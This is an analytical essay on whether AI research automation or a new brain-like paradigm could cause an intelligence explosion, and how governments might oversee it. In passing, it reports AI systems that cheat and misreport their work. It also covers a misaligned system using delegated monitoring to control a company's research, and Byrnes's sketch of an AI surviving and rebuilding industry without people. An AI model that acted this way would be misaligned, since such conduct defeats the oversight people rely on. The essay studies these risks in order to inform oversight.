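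Anthropic has already handed most of the checking of AI activity to automated monitors. They flag about 100,000 records a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues worry that such delegation could give a misaligned system control of a company's research, and that the system could then train its successors to share its aims. This wouldn't require an intelligence explosion. The danger would grow with the share of research and review that AI does, even if progress stayed on trend.

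### Whether progress has sped up inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the loop is affecting the pace of progress comes from METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic staff. In a report published on 5 November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

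METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period begins in March 2024, so this would be a second acceleration, in addition to the one Epoch found.

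Public scores hardly show the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at released models can describe the record as a single step up with Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks this description no longer works once the newer internal models are included. Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The curve outsiders see may therefore be several months out of date. Also, a company that speeds up while behind its competitors doesn't raise the industry's best score until it overtakes them.

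METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though again with a lot of uncertainty. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the rate would now be about 1.2 times the old one. AI still helped mostly by assisting human researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

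In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher estimate: on average, they said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be roughly right if researchers spend much of the time they save waiting for experiments or for each other.

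The twofold figure may exaggerate the real improvement, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That may be so, but without those details outsiders cannot check the central claim.

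However, METR had no obvious wish to find this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. A real speed-up seems more likely than not, though its size is uncertain.

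This still falls short of an intelligence explosion. The economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as faster progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Chan and colleagues cite that work, from July 2026, for the judgment that AI's contribution had not reached the threshold but was probably approaching it. METR's result doesn't show that Anthropic has passed it, since a company can speed up with AI's help while its progress still depends on ever more computers. (Cunningham also worked on the METR report, so the two assessments aren't independent.)

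We also can't tell from one year of data which of Ord's outcomes is under way, a fixed multiple of the old speed or runaway growth. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion.

People disagree even about whether Anthropic has met the threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic has announced that it may meet it soon, while Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has.

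### How researchers read the evidence

In September 2026, before METR's report, Chan and colleagues made the most prominent case so far that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They claim that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion.

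As part of their argument, Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present systems.

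Some extrapolations have AI completing research projects that last months by mid-2028. This depends heavily on which part of METR's series one extends. If task length doubles every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches about 190 hours, or five working weeks, in June 2028. If it doubles every three months, it reaches more than 7,000 hours, or nearly four years of work. Both figures are far beyond the longest tasks METR can reliably test.

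Chan and colleagues acknowledge that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misreport what they have done. They also accept that AI might be superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. They make the fairly modest claim that there is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion that the evidence hasn't ruled out. METR's later findings somewhat strengthen that claim.

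Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of projects and finally runs whole research cycles. The researchers disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

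We can't infer from the interviews what the field as a whole believes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through publications and workshops on self-improving AI, and only about one in seven took part. Company researchers may know more about what internal systems can do, but they also work where most colleagues expect rapid progress.

Some of the respondents' predictions have held up well. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve AI that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. A year later, METR based its estimate on unreleased models. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them, which fits the long waits in Claude's sessions.

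The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anything like an intelligence explosion is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, since organisations change slowly and high test scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work.

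There is good evidence for the last point. A 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite found that many AI-written code changes that pass a standard programming test would not be good enough for the projects they were written for. The gap between twelvefold and twofold at Anthropic also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But their argument is much stronger for the economy as a whole than for the feedback loop. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt the technology, and it knows its own work better than any outside customer does. Slow adoption elsewhere might only keep the loop from showing up in economic statistics, as Yudkowsky expects.

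### What outsiders would need to see

Chan and colleagues set out three priorities for governments:

1. Find out how far companies have automated their research, through standard reports and independent auditors.
2. Develop ways to steer and slow an explosion. These could include safety conditions for further development, limits on how much AI abilities may rise in a given period, and international agreements that countries can verify.
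3. Prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, faster institutions and safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power.

They want this work to start before there is proof of an intelligence explosion, because laws and inspections take years to set up. The first priority is the most urgent, and it is useful even if an explosion is unlikely. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

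*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would fill some of the gaps. Several would help show whether AI is automating its own development. Companies could report how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. They could also report how they divide computing power between uses, and what share of the research budget goes to computers rather than people. If that share grew while the number of researchers fell and progress continued, that would be better evidence of automation than a staff survey. Other measures concern control over AI, such as how often it makes high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert the research.

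No single measure is enough, and averages can mislead. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may still take part in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of research. The loop would already have closed in that line, but a company-wide figure such as 26% would not show it. They therefore want companies to report the level of automation for each kind of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads from start to finish.

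## An intelligence explosion from a method not now in use

If AI companies reported how much of their research they automate, outsiders could more easily follow the companies that build large language models, but the reports would reveal nothing about a team elsewhere working on a different kind of AI. Researchers call a basic way of building AI a paradigm, and each paradigm has its own relation between computing power and ability. If a better paradigm replaced language models, the relation measured for language models would be a poor guide to how able the new systems were or how fast they would improve.

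In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed current case that such a replacement will come, and come abruptly. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.) Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way the brain does, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He estimates that over 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance expect these models to improve smoothly until they are superintelligent.

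### Byrnes's chain of reasoning

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain shows that a learning method exists which can do things language models can't.
2. The core of this method is fairly simple, so people can discover it.
3. The method needs little computing power.
4. Once it produces its first impressive result, little further work separates it from superintelligence.
5. So a small group could build superintelligence suddenly, in a world that isn't expecting it.

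People start companies, build computers and fly to the Moon without help from a more intelligent species. They all have roughly the same kind of brain, which evolved before any of these activities existed. Byrnes contrasts this with AI that can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. The brain does such things, so some algorithm can, and he concludes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm.

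He thinks the brain's method is fairly simple, partly because the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. In his view, the cortex starts out as a nearly uniform learning system with no knowledge in it. The instructions for the whole brain also have to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

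Byrnes's estimate of the computing power is a guess based on his views about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He thinks a system as able and as fast as a person would need about one consumer graphics card, even for training. He expects training to take about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. One commenter used a figure of 3 × 10^23 operations for a human lifetime, 15 times as many, and put their cost at roughly $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 five years later. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so an error of this size would do little damage to his argument.

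The last step depends on a difference between imitating people and learning from scratch. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. This makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would be closer to AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little more. Developers could also make a brain-like system larger and faster than a brain, and copy it. If they got stuck, they could look for the missing details in about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

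| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware for a human-level system | About one consumer graphics card |
| Work between the first impressive result and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Time until the new paradigm arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

### An explosion without self-improvement

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement is effort divided by difficulty. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that effort rises as AI takes over the research. Byrnes assumes low difficulty instead. If 30 person-years are enough to reach superintelligence, a team of 30 people can do it in a year without help from AI, and self-improvement would only shorten that year. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has overemphasized self-improvement, because an AI system that excels at AI research must already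 have the general ability that matters.

So he also expects almost no warning. Language models can already do a lot, so a new method will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't, and by then it will be nearly finished. Its developers would have little reason to sell an early version, since they wouldn't need investors to pay for large numbers of computers, and any engineer preparing a product could be improving the system instead. In his most extreme case, a single training run takes the method from obscurity to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

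In Byrnes's scenario, capability scores, company revenue and AI's share of research at Anthropic would all measure a different technology until the end. World output wouldn't double in four years beforehand, so the scenario would fail Christiano's test for a gradual transition.

Byrnes expects the result to be misaligned unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first, and he thinks it could soon survive without people. A commenter objected that AI needs power stations and supply chains, which would fail within weeks if civilization collapsed. Byrnes replied by imagining that everyone is dead and one AI system, as able as a brilliant scientist, runs on a chip attached to a solar panel. It controls two robots, which collect more chips and panels and build more robots. Solar panels last for decades, so the system has time to rebuild industry. The commenter accepted that this could work,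 slowly and painfully, for a system that didn't need the electricity grid. But the reply depends on the low estimate of the computing power needed, because a system that needed a data centre couldn't run on a few solar panels.

### Whether a simple method could stay hidden

If a far better method exists and is worth a fortune, it seems odd that nobody has found it. Byrnes accepts that such late discoveries are rare, but gives as examples suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin, a baseball bat with a new shape that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases and bats are weak evidence, since few people were trying to improve them. Chain reactions are a better comparison, because they depended on earlier discoveries in physics, and brain-like AI may likewise depend on an insight that nobody has identified yet. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem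 in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. A proof may turn out to be short and elegant.

These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they give no reason to expect that one will be found soon. One reader pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one. A second reader replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments that use about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. The second reader still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress in language models stalls.

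The brain's method may also be less different from current AI than Byrnes believes. One critic cited Beren Millidge, a researcher who knows both neuroscience and AI, for the view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. The critic added that several alternatives to the standard design of language models perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The similar performance could equally mean that all these designs share the same limitation.

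A further objection is that evolution can keep only changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's method should consist of many innovations, each useful when it appeared. One commenter suggested 20 as an illustration. A machine with only some of them might be impressive but expensive, or no better than an unskilled worker, and its developers would still have to find the rest. Another reader replied that engineers who copy a finished machine needn't follow the order in which it developed. Someone who copies a steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

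Byrnes answers that the important parts have to be in place before a system can do anything language models can't. That may be true, but the remaining parts could still be hard to find. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point about simplicity in his comments on the essay. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took years to develop them. The size of the genome limits how long a description of the brain's method can be, but we can infer little from it about how hard the method is to discover.

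### Whether language models get there first

*Foom & Doom 1* does not defend its premise that language models will stall, and Byrnes expected events to settle the question quite soon. Since June 2025, the models have not stalled on the tasks people measure. Their time horizons grew until METR could no longer measure them reliably, and Claude took over more of the research at Anthropic.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes maintains that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation rather than reinforcement learning. One reader took two arguments from it. The first is that a model that imitates text learns something from every token, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it something new. The second is that reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use ways of reasoning it has already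 picked up from people. Byrnes also believes that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning as people do throughout their lives.

Even if Byrnes is right about where the abilities come from, it doesn't follow that progress is about to stall. The record since June 2025 makes an early stall less likely, but it doesn't refute him, because most tests use tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and he is talking about open-ended projects that last for years. A commenter on his 2025 essay suggested judging the question by about 2030 to 2032, when growth in computing power and in easily available text should have slowed. If language models haven't fully automated AI research by then, the commenter argued, a new paradigm is probably necessary.

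Language models might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expected them to help only in the way ordinary research tools do, such as search engines or programming libraries. That is now hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, but METR reportedly also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions by itself, and a new paradigm would be one of those. Byrnes doesn't much care who makes the discovery, since he is worried about what happens afterwards. However, who makes it would affect how much warning people get. If automated researchers at a large company found the method, it could arrive well before 2030, but the company's staff and auditors would have a chance to notice it.

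### Bad versions before good ones

Greenblatt's main objection is that a weaker version of the new method would come first. It would probably need far more computing power than the brain does, so somebody would run it on a large cluster. Developers might also combine it with language models, which would partly merge its gains into the existing trend. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

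Both sides cite Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the best. This fits the idea that AI passes through human level quickly. But Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing power, and Go programs as a group took many years to pass through the human range.

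Byrnes replied that adding imitation to a brain-like system would make it worse, just as someone who automatically repeated what others said would learn less than someone who asked what they meant. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports a different scenario, in which language models first automate a large part of human work and the new method then overtakes them over a year or two, using vast computing power.

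Byrnes also asks what could hold progress back for years after the method begins to work. Greenblatt answers that the first system might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human lifetime of learning, and that removing this disadvantage would take time. Byrnes thinks researchers will have done this work while the method is still a toy, because they will want their experiments to finish quickly. That seems plausible for routine programming, but less so for improvements that only become visible once a system is large. The claim that so little work remains after the first impressive result seems the weakest of the four premises.

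In another comment, a critic gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This is an extreme version of Byrnes's claim, which allows up to two years, so the 3% isn't an estimate for the whole claim. The same critic thought a sudden advance of some kind was more likely, giving about a 20% chance of one worth at least two years of AI progress at some point before AI became vastly superhuman.

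### The debate of 2008

Many of these arguments go back to a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let one small team build an AI system that improved itself and overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought powerful AI would need many small contributions and a lot of detailed knowledge. He expected teams to buy and copy each other's work, so growth would spread through the economy and no single team would get far ahead.

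Language models give both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. A general learning method proved much more useful than the large collections of hand-written knowledge some AI researchers once tried to build, which favours Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But the method became powerful in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars, and several companies have stayed close to each other, as Hanson would expect. Christiano later cited Yudkowsky's expectation that real AI would come from a small group as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. If Byrnes is right, this criticism is premature, because language models aren't the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about.

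Hanson thought the next growth mode might begin with brain emulation. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell behaves and run the whole model on a computer. They would need to copy the brain accurately enough, but not to understand how it learns. A successful emulation would be a worker that its owners could copy and run faster, so the workforce could grow as quickly as people could build computers.

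How abruptly emulation arrives depends on which of its ingredients comes last. If scans and cell models are ready but computers are too slow, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and they will improve as hardware gets cheaper. If the computers are ready but a cell model is missing, the first success could lead to thousands of fast copies almost at once. Either way, observers can track the size of the brains scientists have mapped. They mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and the roughly 140,000 of an adult fruit fly in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map alone doesn't specify how the cells behave. An emulation would be outside the trends in AI scores, but it would depend on visible trends in microscopy, neuroscience and computing.

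### Few large steps or many small ones

Researchers can test part of the 2008 disagreement by measuring whether better algorithms came from a few large steps or many small ones. An earlier study estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

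They trained small models with and without specific innovations and compared how much computing power each version needed. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, and the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

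A simple formula describes an advantage of this kind. If C is the computing power that the new method uses, the old method needs g times as much to match it, where

g = k·C^q

and k and q are constants. When q is 0, the gain is the same at every scale. When q is above 0, the gain keeps growing as developers use more computing power, although nobody has improved the method. If q were 0.25, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing power would roughly triple the gain.

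Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, where the trend among notable models stood in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| The other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

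Since the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the top two changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining factor of about 6.5 needed to reach 22,000-fold might come from better data or from many small innovations that the study left out. The result also depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

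If this is roughly right, algorithmic progress was much less smooth than the usual exponential curve, and forecasters who extended the curve were relying on occasional large discoveries. That favours Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate. But the Transformer's advantage emerged over several years, as companies spent more on computing, rather than all at once in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a very important method may look only slightly better in small experiments, or even worse, so researchers could overlook it. This supports Byrnes's expectation that a new paradigm could look irrelevant at first. But it also suggests that the paradigm's developers would need a lot of computing power to recognise its value and benefit from it, whereas Byrnes expects them to need very little.

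In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) draws a different lesson from the same history, estimating that the core algorithms have become only about ten times as efficient since 2018, apart from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to fitting programs to new hardware. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He thinks this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data.

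Byrnes infers that once people know the basic method, they soon get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. If so, a brain-like method that needed little data and few computers would mature quickly. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, and he has never trained a language model.

One critic listed in reply more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including one that may double training efficiency by itself. The critic also cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that used about a tenth of the computing power of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on one test, with no obvious single cause. Byrnes answered that better data might be the reason, since DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as many books. One of the Gundlach study's researchers added that the study was meant to explain progress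 only up to 2023 and that later innovations were important too.

Estimates of the total pace disagree even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that between 2023 and 2025, the computing power needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with about 3 in the older study. A commenter objected that most of this result came from a few models whose developers had used computing power very inefficiently. Estimates also depend on what people count as progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data as well as better algorithms, so it calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

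The measured growth in efficiency can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that all use the same improved Transformer. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer. We can't infer from these figures how quickly a different paradigm would mature, but they make it risky to assume that future gains will arrive in small, regular steps.

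### A new method that first bends the trend

In a discussion of Christiano's argument that progress is smooth in crowded fields, one critic called the unknown method "Technology X". The critic worried that people can draw the boundaries of a field after the fact. Many inventors were interested in flight when the Wright brothers began, but far fewer were working on heavier-than-air machines. Likewise, if a small team built superintelligence with Technology X, a defender of Christiano could say that AI was a crowded field but Technology X wasn't, which means the theory can be made to fit either outcome and doesn't predict much.

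Christiano replied that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first. In important fields, people notice it and invest a lot before it overtakes the old one, as they did with solar power, digital computers and deep learning. A forecaster then has two continuous curves, one for each technology, and can estimate when they will cross. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five.

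The critic largely accepted this picture and expected most new ideas to change the rate of progress rather than its level, so Technology X would first appear on a graph as a kink. People might have years to react after the kink, but nobody could have calculated the later path from the earlier trend. Another participant doubted there would even be a kink, because new ideas often just keep an existing trend going. For example, chip makers have needed one new technique after another to keep shrinking transistors at the usual pace.

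The amount of warning depends on how far a team can get before others notice. Christiano allowed that a private project might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so that the team's steady progress would look like a jump to outsiders. Byrnes's guess is 0 to 30 person-years. They therefore agree that a secret project of this size is possible, but disagree about whether it would be enough to reach superintelligence. Christiano also thought such surprises were becoming rarer as the field grew.

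Some alternatives to language models already attract a lot of attention. The computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops AI that learns a model of the physical world. If such a well-known company succeeded, investors and competitors would probably notice its early results. That would be closer to Christiano's picture than to Byrnes's.

### What "outside" means for oversight

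"Outside present trends" can mean that a new method is unrelated to those trends, that the trends help people or AI systems find it, or that the chosen measurements don't show it. Governments that want to oversee AI through large data centres would face a different problem in each case.

| Meaning | Argument that supports it | What oversight of large data centres could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to present trends | A small team learns from the brain how to build a better system | Very little, if the method needs only a few chips |
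| Found by means of present trends | Language models do the research, or cheap chips allow many more experiments | Reveal the search, if it happens at a large AI company and inspectors examine the research |
| Invisible in the chosen measurements | A method looks modest at small scale and improves with more computing power | Detect the later expansion, but probably not the discovery |

The meanings can overlap. Byrnes's method would not show up in today's measurements and would be nearly unrelated to the trends in language models. The trend toward cheaper chips would still help it by letting more people experiment. If language models discovered the method, it would result from present trends, even though extrapolating them would not have predicted it.

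Byrnes thinks that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing where every large data centre is and what it runs would then help governments only a little. A rule based on the size of training runs would miss such a system. The European Union's AI Act set the threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, about 500 times his estimate for training a superintelligence.

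If Greenblatt is right, the first powerful version will need a large cluster, and overseers could detect it there. The evidence from the Transformer also supports overseeing large clusters, because limits on computing power would make it harder to find and exploit methods that help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers such methods moderate evidence that an attempt to limit algorithmic progress will fail if it leaves computing power unrestricted. But overseers would have to look beyond the best model's test scores. They could ask companies to report how quickly an unfamiliar method improves with more computing power, even while it is still worse than a language model.

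This wouldn't help with research that needs only a few chips and that people publish openly. Byrnes thinks a ban on such work is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models will help people trying to replace them, since many present their alternatives as more controllable or easier to understand. He would rather researchers work on the safety of brain-like AI now, while it still seems irrelevant. A deliberate slowdown would be possible only if one group was far ahead and kept its algorithms secret, and he thinks even that would gain months at best.

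## Gradual causes and sudden collapse

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to cause an abrupt catastrophe. A catastrophe could also be abrupt if nothing new appeared and all its causes grew slowly, as when a dam collapses under slowly rising water. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writing about existential risk from AI overlooks this possibility.

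### The decisive and accumulative pathways

According to Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, the risk from superintelligent AI is an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to an existential outcome. According to her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms over time, which together weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example of the decisive pathway is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off.

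| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing limited harm |
| **Spread** | Quickly reaches every important part of society | Moves between particular sectors that depend on each other |
| **Course** | Accelerates with nothing to stop it | Harms add up until an event triggers collapse |

Kasirzadeh presents Ord as an explicit defender of the decisive view. She quotes him as using "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", the moment when humanity failed, rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. But this definition doesn't limit how long the causes take to build up. Her own accumulative pathway ends with a triggering event, which Ord could call the catastrophe. She also notes that he has described climate change as a gradual threat, in contrast to nuclear weapons.

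The two sides may disagree more about which causes deserve attention than about what a catastrophe is. If the danger is one superintelligence, Kasirzadeh thinks governments need central control over advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. If harms accumulate, she wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

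### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a scenario she calls the perfect storm MISTER, after the initials of the harms involved. It is set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life.

| Harm | What has built up by 2040 | Its part in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Fake videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Divisions in society hinder attempts to restore order |
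| **Insecurity** | Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and people can't tell real records from fakes | A cyberattack is the trigger, but the pathogens play no part |
| **Surveillance and loss of trust** | Democracies and dictatorships alike monitor their citizens, who censor themselves | Distrust weakens the response |
| **Economic destabilization** | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of all wealth | Unstable markets crash, which leads to unrest |
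| **Rights infringement** | AI systems collect private data and single out groups for unfair scrutiny | Kasirzadeh names it as a cause but gives it no separate role |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, and people riot as services fail. AI errors that were minor in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

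Kasirzadeh argues that a local failure can spread through connected systems, growing as it spreads, and push them past a threshold. Parts of this mechanism have good evidence outside AI. She cites research on electricity grids, where the failure of one power station can cause others to fail, and on financial markets, where a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.

The scenario is only an illustration. Kasirzadeh assigns it no probability, and the time axis of her graph comparing the two pathways has no units. She argues least for the most important step, that the collapse could be irreversible after the blackouts and wars. She doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

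### A tipping point in one equation

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual causes can have sudden effects, but doesn't apply it. A standard example is

dx/dt = c + x − x³

Suppose x measures how badly a society is functioning and c is the pressure from accumulated harms. The left side is the speed at which x changes. This is one of the simplest equations with the kind of tipping point Kasirzadeh has in mind, but it is not a realistic model of a society.

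The society stops changing where the right side is zero. When c is 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because the society returns to them after a small push. The state at 0 is the boundary between them, since x falls to −1 if it starts just below 0 and rises to 1 if it starts just above.

If c rises slowly, the good state moves up a little and the boundary moves down towards it. They meet where the slope of the right side, 1 − 3x², is also zero, which happens at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, and c = x³ − x, or about 0.385. For any higher c the good state no longer exists, and x climbs to the only remaining resting point, at about 1.15.

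| Pressure c | Good state | Smallest sudden push that causes collapse | Recovery time after a small push (1 at c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 11 |
| Above 0.385 | None | – | – |

At c = 0.3, more than three quarters of the way to the tipping point, x has risen by only 0.21. When the good state disappears, x jumps by 1.73.

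A calm trend in x is therefore weak evidence of safety. A society that followed dx/dt = c − 2(x + 1) would have no tipping point, and x would rise by half as much as c. At c = 0.1 both societies would be at about −0.95, so an observer with only early data could hardly tell which was heading for collapse. To tell them apart, the observer would have to understand what keeps the society stable, just as the flood forecaster needs to know the height of the dam.

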